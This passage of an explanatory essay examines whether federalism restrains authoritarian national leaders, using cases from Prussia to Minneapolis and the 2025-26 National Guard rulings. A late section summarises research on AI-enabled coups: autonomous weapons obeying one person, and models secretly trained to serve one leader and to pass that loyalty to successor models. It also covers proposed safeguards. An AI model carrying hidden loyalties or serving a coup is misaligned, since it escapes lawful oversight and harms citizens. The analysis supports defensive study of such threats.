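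The opposition governors could not use money to resist, because their states relied almost entirely on national funds. Their police were too weak to oppose the National Guard, which in Venezuela is a national force. Kaufman and colleagues add that differences in oil wealth and industry made it hard for governors to act together. Federalism was also only part of the explanation. High oil prices paid for popular social programs, and many voters associated the opposition with the discredited parties that had governed before Chávez.

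### The order of seizure

| Country | Already under national control | Taken first | Taken later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The army and most taxes | Prussia's ministries and the Berlin police (1932) | Other states' police and parliaments (1933), then all state powers (1934) |
| Russia | The army and, formally, the police | Supervision of national officials, and governors' seats in the upper house (2000) | Tax revenue (2001), then the election of governors (2004) |
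| Venezuela | The courts, the National Guard and most revenue | Opposition candidates' right to run (2008) | Ports, roads and Caracas's budget (2009) |

Each government began by removing something that could have obstructed its later steps: the largest state's police in Germany, and the governors' influence over national officials and their votes in parliament in Russia. In Venezuela, Chávez already controlled the courts and most of the money, so he could let opponents win some elections and then leave them with few responsibilities. The end of elections is therefore a late warning. Russians still elected their governors in 2003, but the governors had already lost most of their ability to resist Putin.

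These three federations were chosen because their states lost power, so they can show how that happens but not how often. Kaufman and colleagues looked for democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts and civil liberties by an elected government, in 105 countries that were democracies for at least eight years between 1974 and 2021. They found it in 4 of the 18 federations (22 percent) and 17 of the 87 unitary states (20 percent). If one more or one fewer federation had backslid, the first figure would have been 28 or 17 percent, so federalism could still have a moderate effect in either direction. Two of the four backsliding federations then ceased to be democracies by their measure, as did about half of the 17 unitary states.

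They argue that federalism can restrain a national leader only if states control important functions and enough of them have leaders independent of that leader. Venezuela's states fell far short of this, though some in India and Brazil have done better. In Prussia, Papen's opponents governed most of Germany's population and had a police force nearly as large as the army, yet they lost power in an afternoon. The argument only says what states need in order to resist, so Prussia does not refute it, but the case does show that state officials must also be willing to use their powers. Three cases are not enough to tell whether Prussia's ministers would have succeeded if they had fought.

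### How local rulers keep the nation out

Edward Gibson's *Boundary Control* (2012), a study of subnational authoritarianism, gives a good reason to hesitate before concluding that no national government should be able to remove a state's leaders. Gibson argues that the local opposition usually cannot beat the ruler alone, because the ruler controls the province's police, jobs and election rules. Its best hope is to bring in stronger allies from outside, such as a president, a national party or the national press. The ruler therefore tries to keep the conflict local, which Gibson calls boundary control.

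A governor can stay in power partly by controlling the province's connections with the rest of the country. If national grants pass through the governor's office and the governor runs the local branch of a national party, outsiders have few ways to help anyone else in the province. The governor also needs influence in the capital. Reliably delivering votes in presidential elections and in Congress gives the president a reason to leave the province alone. Gibson finds the same exchange in the American South, whose one-party states supplied votes that national Democrats needed.

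One of his cases is Santiago del Estero, a poor province in northern Argentina. Carlos Juárez first became its governor in 1949 and dominated its politics, with interruptions, for half a century. The province has about 2 percent of Argentina's people but elects 3 of the country's 72 senators, and this overrepresentation gave presidents more reason to want its ruler's support. Juárez's intelligence chief kept files on some 40,000 people.

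Juárez lost control of the boundary after February 2003, when two young women were found murdered and suspicion fell on people connected to the government. Relatives and church groups held weekly marches, and national newspapers and human rights officials began to investigate. Juárez's wife, Mercedes Aragonés, was then governor. In April 2004 President Néstor Kirchner, with Congress's approval, removed her and put a national commissioner in charge of the province.

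Kirchner's commissioner had powers much like those Papen had taken in Prussia, but the province held a new election within a year, and an opposition candidate, Gerardo Zamora, won. Argentina had also sent a commissioner to Santiago del Estero in 1993, after unpaid public workers burned government buildings. That intervention restored order and the province's finances but left Juárez's political network intact, and voters returned him to office in 1995. The 2004 intervention was more successful, but it did not produce much competition for long. Zamora and his wife, Claudia Ledesma Abdala, held the governorship between them for the next twenty years.

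## Subnational resistance to national executives, and whether it works

Venezuela's opposition governors had few powers of their own, so their defeat is weak evidence about what stronger states can do. Kaufman and colleagues compared Venezuela with the three other backsliding federations in their study: the United States under Trump from 2017 to 2021, Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro from 2019 to 2023, and India under Narendra Modi since 2014. They found no sign that federalism prevents backsliding on average, but concluded that it helped democracy survive in the United States and Brazil.

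### What a comparison of 105 democracies can detect

The study relies on V-Dem, a research project that scores countries' political systems from 0 to 1. The study counted a country as a democracy in any year it scored at least 0.5 on an index of free and fair elections. It defined backsliding as a statistically significant fall from the country's peak on a broader index, which also covers courts, civil liberties and limits on the executive. By this measure 52 countries had declined, and the study kept the 21 that had also declined on at least two other democracy ratings.

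Among the countries that backslid, the federations' scores fell by an average of 0.28, compared with 0.18 for the others. But Kaufman and colleagues had only four federations to average, so the difference could easily be chance. Without Venezuela, the federations' average drop is 0.20.

With so few federations, the study could have detected only a very large benefit. Because 17 of the 87 unitary states backslid, the rate among the 18 federations would have been statistically significantly lower, by the usual standard, only if none of them had backslid. Even if federalism cut the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, there would be about a 60 percent chance that at least one of the 18 would backslide, and then the difference would not be significant.

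Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If federalism lowered the risk from 20 to 10 percent where states were strong and independent, but raised it from 20 to 30 percent in an equal number of federations where a ruling party used the states to entrench itself, the average would stay at 20 percent. Kaufman and colleagues expect such a mix because they think federalism helps only where states are both powerful and politically independent.

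Their data do not support the idea that strong regions are enough to prevent backsliding. When they replaced the division between federal and unitary countries with a score for regional authority, most of their models found no relationship with backsliding, and in two of them more regional self-rule was associated with more backsliding. They treat these results as exploratory because the models control for almost nothing else. The models also leave out who governs the regions, which they consider equally important.

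Many unitary countries also have elected mayors and regional councils, which makes them an awkward comparison group for federal countries. Michel (2024), in *The Subnational Roots of Democratic Stability*, argues that opposition parties can use the resources and visibility of subnational office to compete better in national elections. If so, opposition-run cities may protect democracy in unitary Poland or Turkey much as opposition-run states do in Brazil, and a comparison of federal with unitary countries would miss the effect.

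### The American election of 2020

Trump could not overturn his 2020 defeat without help from state officials. Republicans fully controlled 22 states, which had 219 of the 270 electoral votes a candidate needs, so he also needed help in states where Democrats held at least some power. Trump and his allies filed 62 lawsuits, most in state courts, and lost 61.

Some Republican officials also refused Trump. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, rejected his request to "find" 11,780 votes. Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman (2020) had argued in *Federalism for the Worst Case* that states block common routes to authoritarianism because their election officials, judges, police and prosecutors do not owe their jobs to the national government. Raffensperger is a good example, since Trump had an obvious reason to dismiss him but no power to do so. Georgia's 16 electoral votes alone would not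 have changed the result, but officials in other states faced similar pressure.

### Brazil's governors and Bolsonaro

Bolsonaro's allies won 13 of Brazil's 27 governorships in 2018, but several soon broke with him, including João Doria of São Paulo, a likely rival for the presidency. The conflict grew in 2020, when Bolsonaro played down COVID-19 and most governors restricted businesses and gatherings anyway.

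In March 2020 Bolsonaro issued a decree that let the president decide which businesses were essential and could stay open. On April 15 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled that states and municipalities shared authority over public health, and that the president's list had to respect their powers. Bolsonaro added gyms and hair salons to the list in May, and many governors kept them closed.

São Paulo state also owns a vaccine maker, the Butantan Institute, which had arranged to produce a Chinese vaccine. Bolsonaro canceled his own health minister's plan to buy it in October 2020. Three months later São Paulo gave the country's first approved dose, and the national vaccination program relied on Butantan for most of its early supply.

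These events are better evidence that states can defeat a president's policy than that they protect liberty. The governors were restricting what people could do, while Bolsonaro presented himself as the defender of people's freedom to work. Shopkeepers who agreed with him still had to close when a governor ordered it. The governors did protect their states' power to govern themselves, and the restrictions probably saved many lives.

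The governors' motives were partly selfish. *The Last Check on Presidential Power?* (IACL-AIDC Blog, 2024) argues that governors in Brazil and Argentina restrain authoritarian presidents to protect their own money and autonomy, whether or not they care about democracy. Madison would have expected this, but it also suggests that a president who leaves governors' budgets alone will meet less resistance.

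Governors played a smaller part in the 2022 election, which Bolsonaro lost by 1.8 percentage points. A national electoral court ran the election and quickly confirmed the result. The governors' main contribution concerned the state military police, whose members had joined rallies for Bolsonaro. In 2021, 25 of the 27 governors pledged to keep these forces within the law, and few officers took part in the protests after the vote. When a mob stormed government buildings in the capital in January 2023, the loyalty of the federal district's governor came into question, and a national judge suspended him for 90 days.

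Kaufman and colleagues argue that federalism also protected the national courts indirectly. Bolsonaro would have needed a disciplined majority in Congress to take them over, and Brazil's parties, with their strong local roots, never gave him one. This is plausible, but Brazil's voting system also splits Congress among many parties, so federalism deserves only part of the credit. *Federalism as a Tool of Autocratic Consolidation* (IACL-AIDC Blog, 2026) is more pessimistic about Brazil, citing 5,500 municipalities that depend on others for money and a high court that rarely resists centralized emergency measures. The court's 2020 ruling was a large exception.

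### India's opposition states since 2014

In India, the national government appoints each state's governor, who is a mostly ceremonial official, and an elected chief minister runs the state. When Modi took office in 2014, his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and its allies governed 8 of the 29 states. By 2018 they governed 21, mostly by winning state elections.

India's national government can suspend an elected state government in exceptional circumstances. It tried this in two opposition states in 2016, and the Supreme Court reversed it both times. But in 2018, the appointed governor of Jammu and Kashmir dissolved the state's legislature while opposition parties were trying to form a government. A year later Modi's government abolished the state, the only one with a Muslim majority, and put its territory under national control.

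Appointed governors have also held up state bills. In April 2025 India's Supreme Court ruled that Tamil Nadu's governor had acted unlawfully in blocking ten bills, and set deadlines for governors to act on bills. In November a larger panel of the same court advised that judges could not impose deadlines, although they could intervene if a governor delayed indefinitely.

India's Enforcement Directorate, a national agency that investigates financial crime, has pursued opposition politicians. In early 2024, shortly before a national election, it arrested Hemant Soren and Arvind Kejriwal, who led the governments of Jharkhand and Delhi. Soren resigned just before his arrest, returned to office after getting bail, and won re-election that November. Kejriwal's party lost Delhi to the BJP the following February.

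Courts have given the states some help against these agencies. Oleschak Pillai's *Between Contestation and Coercion* describes an order that halted the directorate's investigation of a liquor company owned by Tamil Nadu. In another case, the Supreme Court let West Bengal sue over investigations that a national police agency had continued after the state withdrew its consent, though neither ruling was final.

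States have found financial pressure harder to resist. According to Oleschak Pillai, Indian states control 37 percent of public resources but are responsible for 62.4 percent of spending. When Kerala, Tamil Nadu and West Bengal refused to join a national schools program, the national government withheld money it owed them under a separate program. Kerala signed up in October 2025 but asked for a pause within days because a coalition partner objected. West Bengal also lost its funds for a rural jobs program. The national government cited corruption, while Oleschak Pillai sees a pattern of punishing states on unrelated matters.

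Indian states run by opposition parties have slowed some national policies by refusing to carry them out. Several said they would not apply a 2019 law that gave non-Muslim migrants from three neighboring countries a faster route to citizenship. But in 2024 the national government bypassed the states by taking applications online and sending these to committees led by census and postal officials.

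Kaufman and colleagues conclude that India's states could not stop the country's decline into what V-Dem calls an electoral autocracy, because the states were too weak and the ruling party or its allies governed too many of them. Some scholars of India think that label is premature. In the 2024 election the BJP lost its parliamentary majority, and Modi needed two regional parties to stay in power. Both parties' leaders ran state governments, which gave those states new influence in the capital.

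### Minneapolis, December 2025 to February 2026

American states have more power than Indian ones, but Minnesota could not keep national officers out. In December 2025 the Trump administration began Operation Metro Surge, an immigration crackdown centered on Minneapolis and St. Paul, citing alleged public-program fraud involving residents of Somali descent. FOX 9's *Operation Metro Surge* (2026) reports that there were about 3,000 national officers at the peak. Governor Tim Walz, a Democrat, said the usual number was 150.

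Officers killed two American citizens who had been observing the operation, Renee Good on January 7 and Alex Pretti on January 24. Axios' *ICE surge in Minnesota is over, border czar Homan says* (2026) describes reports of racial profiling and aggressive conduct, and notes that more than a dozen national prosecutors in Minnesota quit over the surge and the handling of the shooting investigations.

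The state and the two cities sued, arguing that the surge was an unconstitutional attempt to coerce them. At the end of January, Judge Katherine Menendez declined to stop the surge. An analysis from Marquette University Law School explains that the rule against commandeering fit poorly because the officers were, in an important sense, doing the work themselves rather than making Minnesota's officials do it. Bulman-Pozen points out in Just Security that states now often have better arguments from statutes and the separation of powers, because they are usually opposing a president acting without Congress.

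Local officials kept withholding their help from immigration officers. The jail in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, works with them only if they have a warrant signed by a judge, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. The county attorney, Mary Moriarty, investigated the officers' conduct even though national officials had excluded state and local investigators from their inquiries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) emphasizes this power to investigate and prosecute, which reverses the roles of the civil rights era, when national officials stepped in against violent local police. The power is limited because national officers can escape state charges if they reasonably did what national law authorized.

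In late January Trump replaced the operation's commander, Greg Bovino, with Tom Homan, his chief adviser on border enforcement. On February 12 Homan announced that the surge was ending, citing more than 4,000 arrests and "unprecedented cooperation" from local police. The county sheriff and Walz both said their policies had not changed. One of Homan's concessions was to spread officers around the state to collect inmates on their release date, which spared sheriffs the legal risk of holding people longer. He also gave officers body cameras.

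Minnesota's refusal to help greatly increased the number of officers needed for enforcement, but did not prevent it. The national government used 20 times its normal force in a state with less than 2 percent of the country's people. The same coverage nationwide would take roughly 175,000 officers. A president can staff such an operation in only a few places at a time, and Homan said some of the officers would move to other parts of the country.

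It is harder to say how much the state's resistance contributed to the withdrawal. Polls had turned sharply against the operation, members of Congress had objected, and residents had filmed what officers did, all of which could have happened in a unitary country. State and local officials helped the opposition with lawsuits, investigations and a public platform, but the deaths of Good and Pretti probably did more to change national opinion.

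The political scientist Nicholas Jacobs nevertheless sees the conflict as the federal system working as designed. In *Federal power meets local resistance in Minneapolis* (2026), he argues that several governments claimed authority over the same streets, that none could be the sole legitimate authority, and that the clash took place in public and in a particular community. On his account, federalism "keeps power contestable" and forces the national government to explain and defend its actions, but does not block national power. Jacobs admits that federal institutions such as the Electoral College also helped Trump win office.

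This describes what happened well, but it is hard to prove wrong. If the officers had stayed another year while Minnesota sued and protested, power would still have been contested. Jacobs's argument needs a standard for how much contest is enough and how much harm is acceptable in the meantime. Walz proposed $10 million in aid for businesses that had lost revenue, and local officials expected the damage to families and schools to last.

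### Whether national governments can punish resistance until it stops

The legal scholar James Gardner expects subnational resistance to authoritarian national governments to fail in the long run, though he allows that it may succeed in particular cases. In *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?* (2026), he argues that a federation whose members disagree about democracy itself will face escalating conflict. Subnational governments often resist authoritarian policies, and authoritarian national governments tend to punish and suppress them for it. He thinks the most likely result, in both federal and unitary countries, is competitive authoritarianism, in which opposition parties contest real elections but the government tilts the courts, the media and the rules against them.

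Gardner had explained why in an earlier Eurac Research essay, *Can federalism protect subnational units from national authoritarianism?* In a democracy, states influence the national government through a second chamber, independent courts, party contacts and a free press. An autocrat closes these channels. States can then only refuse, defy or secede, all of which are more dangerous when the government is willing to use violence. Ruling-party members in opposition states may also side with the national government against their own state. Gardner compared the likely outcome to Hong Kong's "slow strangulation" by Beijing.

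Hong Kong is a poor guide to California or São Paulo because its people could not vote China's rulers out, and Beijing could reinterpret any constitutional protection they had. In India, which is a closer comparison, Oleschak Pillai finds the escalation that Gardner predicts. The United States has seen escalation too. *Agonistic Federalism* (Huq and Clopton, 2026) describes a sudden increase in hostility between Washington and the states in the first six months of Trump's second term. That hostility came to include National Guard deployments and demands for voter records, as well as the grant conditions and prosecutions already described.

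*Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026), on the website decentralization.net, draws a more hopeful conclusion from Gardner's own article. States can slow a national takeover if the constitution firmly protects their powers, their leaders answer to their own voters, and they have their own money and courts willing to defend them. Even when they lose a dispute, they can keep opposition parties and civic groups alive until national politics changes. Without their own money or independent courts, they may end up carrying out the authoritarian policies themselves.

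Both views predict resistance followed by punishment, so examples of punishment don't favor either one. They differ over whether well-protected states keep resisting. Kerala, which depended on national money, signed the schools agreement, while Hennepin County kept its jail policy through a ten-week deployment. That fits the conditional view, but Soren's re-election in Jharkhand, a poor state that also depends on national funds, shows that an elected leader with local support can survive politically without fiscal independence. A few cases like these can show that protection is possible, but not how often it works.

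Part of the disagreement is about timing. Gardner asks whether free states could survive under a government that is already authoritarian, while Kaufman and colleagues ask whether states can stop a government from becoming authoritarian. Governors in Brazil and election officials in the United States acted while national courts were still independent and national elections could still remove the president. They might have succeeded for that reason, and the same officials could fail ten years into an entrenched autocracy, so the two findings are compatible.

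The leaders' popularity is a more serious problem for Kaufman and colleagues' argument. Chávez and Modi won repeated national elections, and their parties also won most of the states. Bolsonaro and Trump lost re-election and faced many hostile governors. A popular leader tends to control more states and meet less resistance elsewhere, so four cases cannot separate the effect of state governments from that of public opinion. The best evidence for a separate effect comes from events that popularity cannot explain, such as Raffensperger's refusal to change a count after people had voted.

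American states also could not protect the country from its voters' later choices. Trump won the 2024 election, returned to office in January 2025, and used national power against the states more aggressively than before. The resistance in 2020 had preserved a fair vote count, and in 2024 a fair count favored him. Gardner's prediction is about the long run, and the 2028 presidential election will test it further.

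## Who commands the soldiers: state forces from the militia to the rulings of 2025 and 2026

The immigration officers in Minneapolis worked for the national government, so Minnesota's governor had no claim to command them. Governors command the National Guard until the president takes it into national service. The Guard grew out of the militia that Madison expected to outnumber any national army, but since 1903 Congress has gradually turned it into a reserve of the national army.

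### How the militia became a national reserve

The Constitution divides control of the militia between the national government and the states. Congress can provide for calling out the militia to enforce national law, put down insurrections and repel invasions, while the states appoint the officers and do the training. In 1792 Congress required almost every free white man from 18 to 44 to enroll and bring his own gun. It also let the president call these men out against people who resisted national law, but only after a judge had certified that the courts and marshals could not overcome the resistance. George Washington obtained this certification from a Supreme Court justice before he sent militia against Pennsylvania's tax rebels in 1794. Congress dropped the requirement the next year, and in 1807 it let presidents use regular soldiers in any situation where they could call out the militia.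 Today's Insurrection Act grew out of these laws.

The governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut held back their militias in 1812 because they disputed that there was any invasion to repel. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a case about a private who had not reported for duty in that war, the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. Several governors of slave states still rejected Lincoln's call for men in 1861.

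The old militia decayed mostly because nobody paid for it. Men stopped turning up to drill, and by the late nineteenth century volunteer companies, which many states called the National Guard, had taken over most of its duties. The Militia Act of 1903 offered these companies federal money and weapons if they drilled regularly and met the army's standards. In 1916 Congress began paying members for their drills and required them to swear obedience to the president as well as the governor. Since 1933, people who join a state's Guard have also joined a national reserve, so the president can send them to fight abroad.

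In the mid-1980s, some governors refused to let Guard members train in Honduras, where President Ronald Reagan's administration was supporting rebels against the government of neighboring Nicaragua. Congress then took away another part of governors' control by barring them from withholding consent to training abroad on the basis of its location or purpose. Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, sued, citing the states' constitutional authority to train the militia.

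In *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Governor Perpich of Minnesota. It reasoned that Guard members leave the state militia when the federal government orders them to active duty, and rejoin it when they return. The Court noted that the federal government supplied almost all of the Guard's money and equipment. A state that wanted soldiers the president could not take could maintain a separate force at its own expense. About twenty states have one, but these forces are small and mostly help after disasters.

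Madison's militiamen would have owned their weapons. A governor who wanted to resist a president by force today would have to use soldiers whom the president can legally command and equipment that the federal government bought.

### Little Rock, 1957

The president's power to take control of a state's National Guard has also protected people from their governor. On September 2, 1957, Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas sent the state's Guard to Central High School in Little Rock, which was about to admit nine Black pupils under a court-approved desegregation plan. Faubus said he was preventing violence. Two days later the soldiers turned the pupils away, and fifteen-year-old Elizabeth Eckford, who had come alone, had to walk back through a hostile crowd.

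A federal judge ordered Faubus to stop interfering on September 20, and he withdrew the Guard. When the nine tried again three days later, the city police faced a mob of about a thousand people and took the pupils out of the school for their safety.

The next day, Eisenhower used the Insurrection Act to send about a thousand paratroopers and call the entire Arkansas National Guard, some 10,000 men, into federal service. Calling up the Guard gave him more troops and took them away from Faubus. Soldiers escorted the pupils to class on September 25, and Guard members later replaced the paratroopers and stayed for the rest of the school year. Faubus still had other powers, which he used to close the city's public high schools for the whole following school year.

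If governors could have vetoed the president's use of the Guard, Faubus could have kept control of the Arkansas Guard. Little Rock is also evidence that part-time soldiers do not reliably follow local opinion, since the Arkansas Guard kept the pupils out of the school on the governor's orders and then protected them on the president's orders that same autumn.

### The laws on using soldiers at home

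The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly permits it. Southern Democrats wanted the act because federal troops had been policing elections and protecting Black voters. The act does not cover National Guard members under a governor's command. A president who federalizes the Guard therefore takes command of soldiers who can do less police work than before, unless an exception applies.

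The Insurrection Act is the main exception. It lets the president use the Guard or regular troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The president can also act without a request when obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce national law through the courts, or when violence or conspiracy obstructs national law or deprives people of rights that their state fails to protect.

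A less familiar law, section 12406 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the president federalize the Guard but does not authorize the use of regular soldiers. The president may use it only when the country faces a foreign invasion or the danger of one, when there is a rebellion against the national government or the danger of one, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws" (Somin 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*). Before 2025, the best-known use of this power was in 1970, when Richard Nixon had troops sort mail during a postal strike.

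### Los Angeles, June to December 2025

On June 6, 2025, immigration officers began a series of raids in Los Angeles, and protests followed, some of them violent. The next day Trump invoked section 12406 to call up California's Guard over Governor Newsom's objections. He called up 2,000 members at first and soon more than 4,000, and he also sent about 700 Marines. According to *Court upholds president's control of California Guard*, by the Guard's professional association, NGAUS, no president since 1965 had deployed a state's Guard without its governor's permission. The troops mainly guarded the federal building downtown. Mayor Karen Bass and other local officials said that the city's police and the state's highway patrol had quelled the protests, according to HeySoCal's *Judge again blocks California Guard deployment in Los Angeles*.

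California sued, and Judge Charles Breyer ordered Trump to return the troops on June 12. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, suspended the order the same day. A week later, three of its judges unanimously found that Trump had probably met the condition about regular forces. They rejected his claim that courts could not review the decision at all, but set a lenient test. The Ninth Circuit's *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025) restates that test as requiring the president's decision to reflect "a colorable assessment of the facts and law within a range of honest judgment". An assessment is "colorable", roughly, if a reasonable case exists for it, even if a judge would have decided differently.

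The troops therefore stayed while the case continued. Some went to Oregon after a judge there blocked the use of Oregon's own Guard, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization*. By December about 300 remained under national command, only about 100 of them in the Los Angeles area. Breyer ruled on December 10 that the orders extending the deployment were unlawful, because the city had been calm for months.

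### Chicago and the meaning of "regular forces"

In October 2025 Trump federalized about 300 members of the Illinois Guard to protect immigration officers and buildings around Chicago, and brought in about 200 from Texas with its governor's agreement. Judge April Perry blocked the deployment. She examined the law's history and concluded that its phrase "regular forces" meant the full-time armed forces, not civilian law enforcement as both sides had assumed. An appeals court also ruled for Illinois, without deciding what the phrase meant.

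On December 23, the Supreme Court voted six to three against lifting Perry's order. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* explains that six justices accepted Perry's definition. A president may therefore call up the Guard only when unable to carry out the law with the army, which seems backward today. The rule made more sense in 1908, when Congress passed the relevant wording, because state militias had a reputation for poor discipline and needless bloodshed.

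Five of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett and Jackson, went further. They reasoned that section 12406 probably applies only where the army could legally enforce the law. The Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids the army to do so, and Trump had invoked no statute that would permit it. His lawyers claimed that the Constitution itself lets a president use soldiers to protect federal staff and property, and that such protection did not count as enforcing the law, so the Act did not apply. The five justices answered that, if so, Trump could not use section 12406, because it allows a call-up only for enforcing the law.

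Justice Kavanaugh would have ruled against Trump on the narrower ground that the president had not yet determined that the army was inadequate. Justices Alito and Thomas dissented and accepted nearly all of the administration's arguments. Justice Gorsuch asked when, if ever, the Constitution allows the professional military to enforce the law at home, but he dissented because he thought the Court had too little briefing to settle such questions.

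The ruling was an interim order, so the Court decided only what was likely to be correct. Goldsmith (2025), in *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois*, expected the ruling to end the call-ups in California and Oregon too, because lower courts must follow it. On December 31 Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, and the Ninth Circuit ordered him to return the last California troops. Trump promised to come back "perhaps in a much different and stronger form".

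### Newsom v. Trump, October 2026

On October 23, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the original Los Angeles call-up was probably illegal, and it upheld Breyer's order. The administration had also relied on the condition about rebellion, but the court held that this claim failed even the lenient test from 2025, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), a statement from Newsom's office. The troops had gone home long before, so the decision matters mainly for any future deployment.

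Legal scholars disagree about how much the ruling restrains a president. Somin thinks it confirms that the president should get only limited deference. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History*, agrees with the result but objects that the court called its approach "highly deferential". If judges treated the Insurrection Act the same way, they could uphold many deployments they thought unwise or unnecessary. Braver would instead give the president broad deference on only one of the act's four grounds for deployment, according to EconoTimes' *Scholar Says Insurrection Act History Narrows Presidential Deference* (2026).

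The Insurrection Act would give a president advantages. Goldsmith points out that its wording is broad, it covers regular troops as well as the Guard, it overrides the Posse Comitatus Act, and old precedents favor deference. Invoking it would still be awkward for this administration. To justify calling up the Guard, its lawyers had told the Supreme Court, in what Just Security calls "a stunning concession", that regular soldiers were so poorly suited to the streets of Chicago that using them would "significantly impede" immigration enforcement.

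### Whether states or courts did the checking

Courts ended the deployments in cases that the states brought. Governors who had lost command of their troops had an obvious legal injury and lawyers ready to sue within days. Their police also handled the protests, which made it harder to argue that the president needed soldiers. No governor tried to keep the Guard by force. The states contributed little to the winning legal argument. Illinois adopted it only after Marty Lederman, a law professor, had urged it on the Supreme Court and the justices had asked for more briefing.

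This protection was slow. California's troops spent more than six months under national command, and the appeals court's ruling on the original order came sixteen months after Trump signed it. The protection also depended on the administration's willingness to obey the courts. The states were also divided. Texas's governor helped the president send soldiers into Illinois, whereas Madison had imagined neighboring states joining forces against an overreaching national government.

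Governors have more leverage when the president needs their consent. The president directly commands the Guard of Washington, D.C., which is not a state, but has relied on governors for extra troops. In June 2026 Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, threatened to withdraw her state's troops if they worked for Trump's task force in the capital (Lonsdorf, *Michigan governor threatens to pull troops from D.C.*, 2026). She was one of four Democratic governors who had sent troops ahead of the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. Such a threat is weak if friendlier governors will replace the troops. In November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved sending 60 vehicles to expand the Washington patrols (Parks, *Hegseth expands National Guard patrols in DC with military vehicles and boats*, 2026).

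### If machines could replace soldiers

All these deployments needed people willing to serve in them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this need has long made it hard to seize power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, but their leaders still had to win over those battalions and persuade the rest of the army not to intervene. Established democracies have had few coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Autonomous weapons that obeyed one person would remove the need for soldiers' cooperation.

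Military AI could be openly loyal to a president, who is the legal commander of the armed forces and has a respectable reason to ask that it follow presidential orders, especially during a crisis. The head of an AI company might also secretly train its models to serve that person, then have those models train their successors the same way, until an army bought systems built with them. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else might take over machines the army had designed properly, or use AI to build a new force before anyone noticed.

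A president with such a force would not need the Guard, so a governor would have no troops to withhold and no loss of command to challenge in court. In 2025 the administration valued the Guard for its members' local knowledge and ties to the community. Autonomous weapons would have no ties to the protesters. They could also remove the staffing limits that confined operations like the one in Minneapolis to a few places at a time. Courts could still rule against the president, but they have no soldiers. Whether the machines withdrew after a ruling would depend on how their designers had built them to respond to court orders.

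The Guard might have autonomous weapons too, but the federal government buys nearly all of the Guard's equipment and would probably write the specifications. Someone would have to decide in advance what a weapon does when the governor and the president give it conflicting orders.

By late 2026, armies had automated parts of fighting but had not replaced their soldiers. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position and its defenders using only remotely controlled drones and ground robots. Militaries also used software to pick out targets and guide drones in their final approach. Patrolling a city, detaining people and guarding a building for months still took soldiers or police. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios require robots that can fully replace soldiers and AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote. They note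 that forecasts vary widely, but that many researchers and company leaders think AI could plausibly overtake human experts within five or ten years. They consider this likely enough to be worth preparing for.

One objection is that human soldiers are a weaker check than this argument suggests. The Arkansas Guard obeyed Faubus, thousands of Californians served in a deployment that a court later found illegal, and Prussia's ministers gave way to Papen without armed resistance. But guarding a building under a disputed order is much easier to accept than firing on a crowd or arresting a legislature, so the risk of refusal probably matters most for the orders that would do the most damage.

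A well-designed machine might refuse illegal orders more reliably than a person, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law. That training is harder when the law is in dispute. In June 2025 a district judge thought the Los Angeles call-up illegal, and three appeals judges then let it go ahead. Sixteen months later the appeals court found it illegal by a single vote. A machine that made its own legal judgment could have reached either answer. It would be safer for the machine to obey the court order in force at the time, but it would then have stayed in Los Angeles as long as the soldiers did.

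Other Forethought proposals would spread control among more people. No single official should command enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders would pass through several officers or need several approvals, possibly with a judge able to veto them. Armies would buy from competing developers, and independent auditors would search the models for hidden loyalties. A leader determined to seize power might remove these rules. Davidson and colleagues reply that some of them, such as terms in suppliers' contracts, are hard for one side to change alone, and that many would-be rulers act only when they see an easy opportunity.

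A federation could also require a governor's approval before the national government used armed machines inside a state. The same rule for soldiers would have let Faubus block Eisenhower. Allowing a court to override the governor would have prevented that, since a judge had ordered Faubus to stop interfering four days before the paratroopers arrived.

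## National databases, shared AI suppliers and control of compute

The national government has already begun collecting records it used to need the states to provide, while machines that could replace soldiers are still some way off. An agency that wants a state's license files, benefit records or voter rolls has to ask the state, which can refuse, set conditions, or provide information about one person without sharing the whole file.

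A state's leverage from holding data is easier to lose than its leverage from supplying labor. A sheriff who helps with immigration arrests this year can stop next year, but once a state hands over its files, the national government has its own copy and a later governor can withhold only the updates. Updates matter because people move, die and change their names. If a tenth of the entries went out of date each year, about 81 percent would still be right after two years and 59 percent after five. The state would slowly regain some leverage, unless it had also promised to keep sending updates.

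The Washington Times (2026) explains that a national copy of complete voter rolls would let the federal government find people registered in two states and check for voters who have died or are not citizens. States can do some of this themselves. In 2012 several founded the Electronic Registration Information Center, which compares its members' rolls after scrambling the most sensitive details. But nine states left it in 2022 and 2023, which weakened the main alternative to a national list.

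### How SAVE became a national search tool

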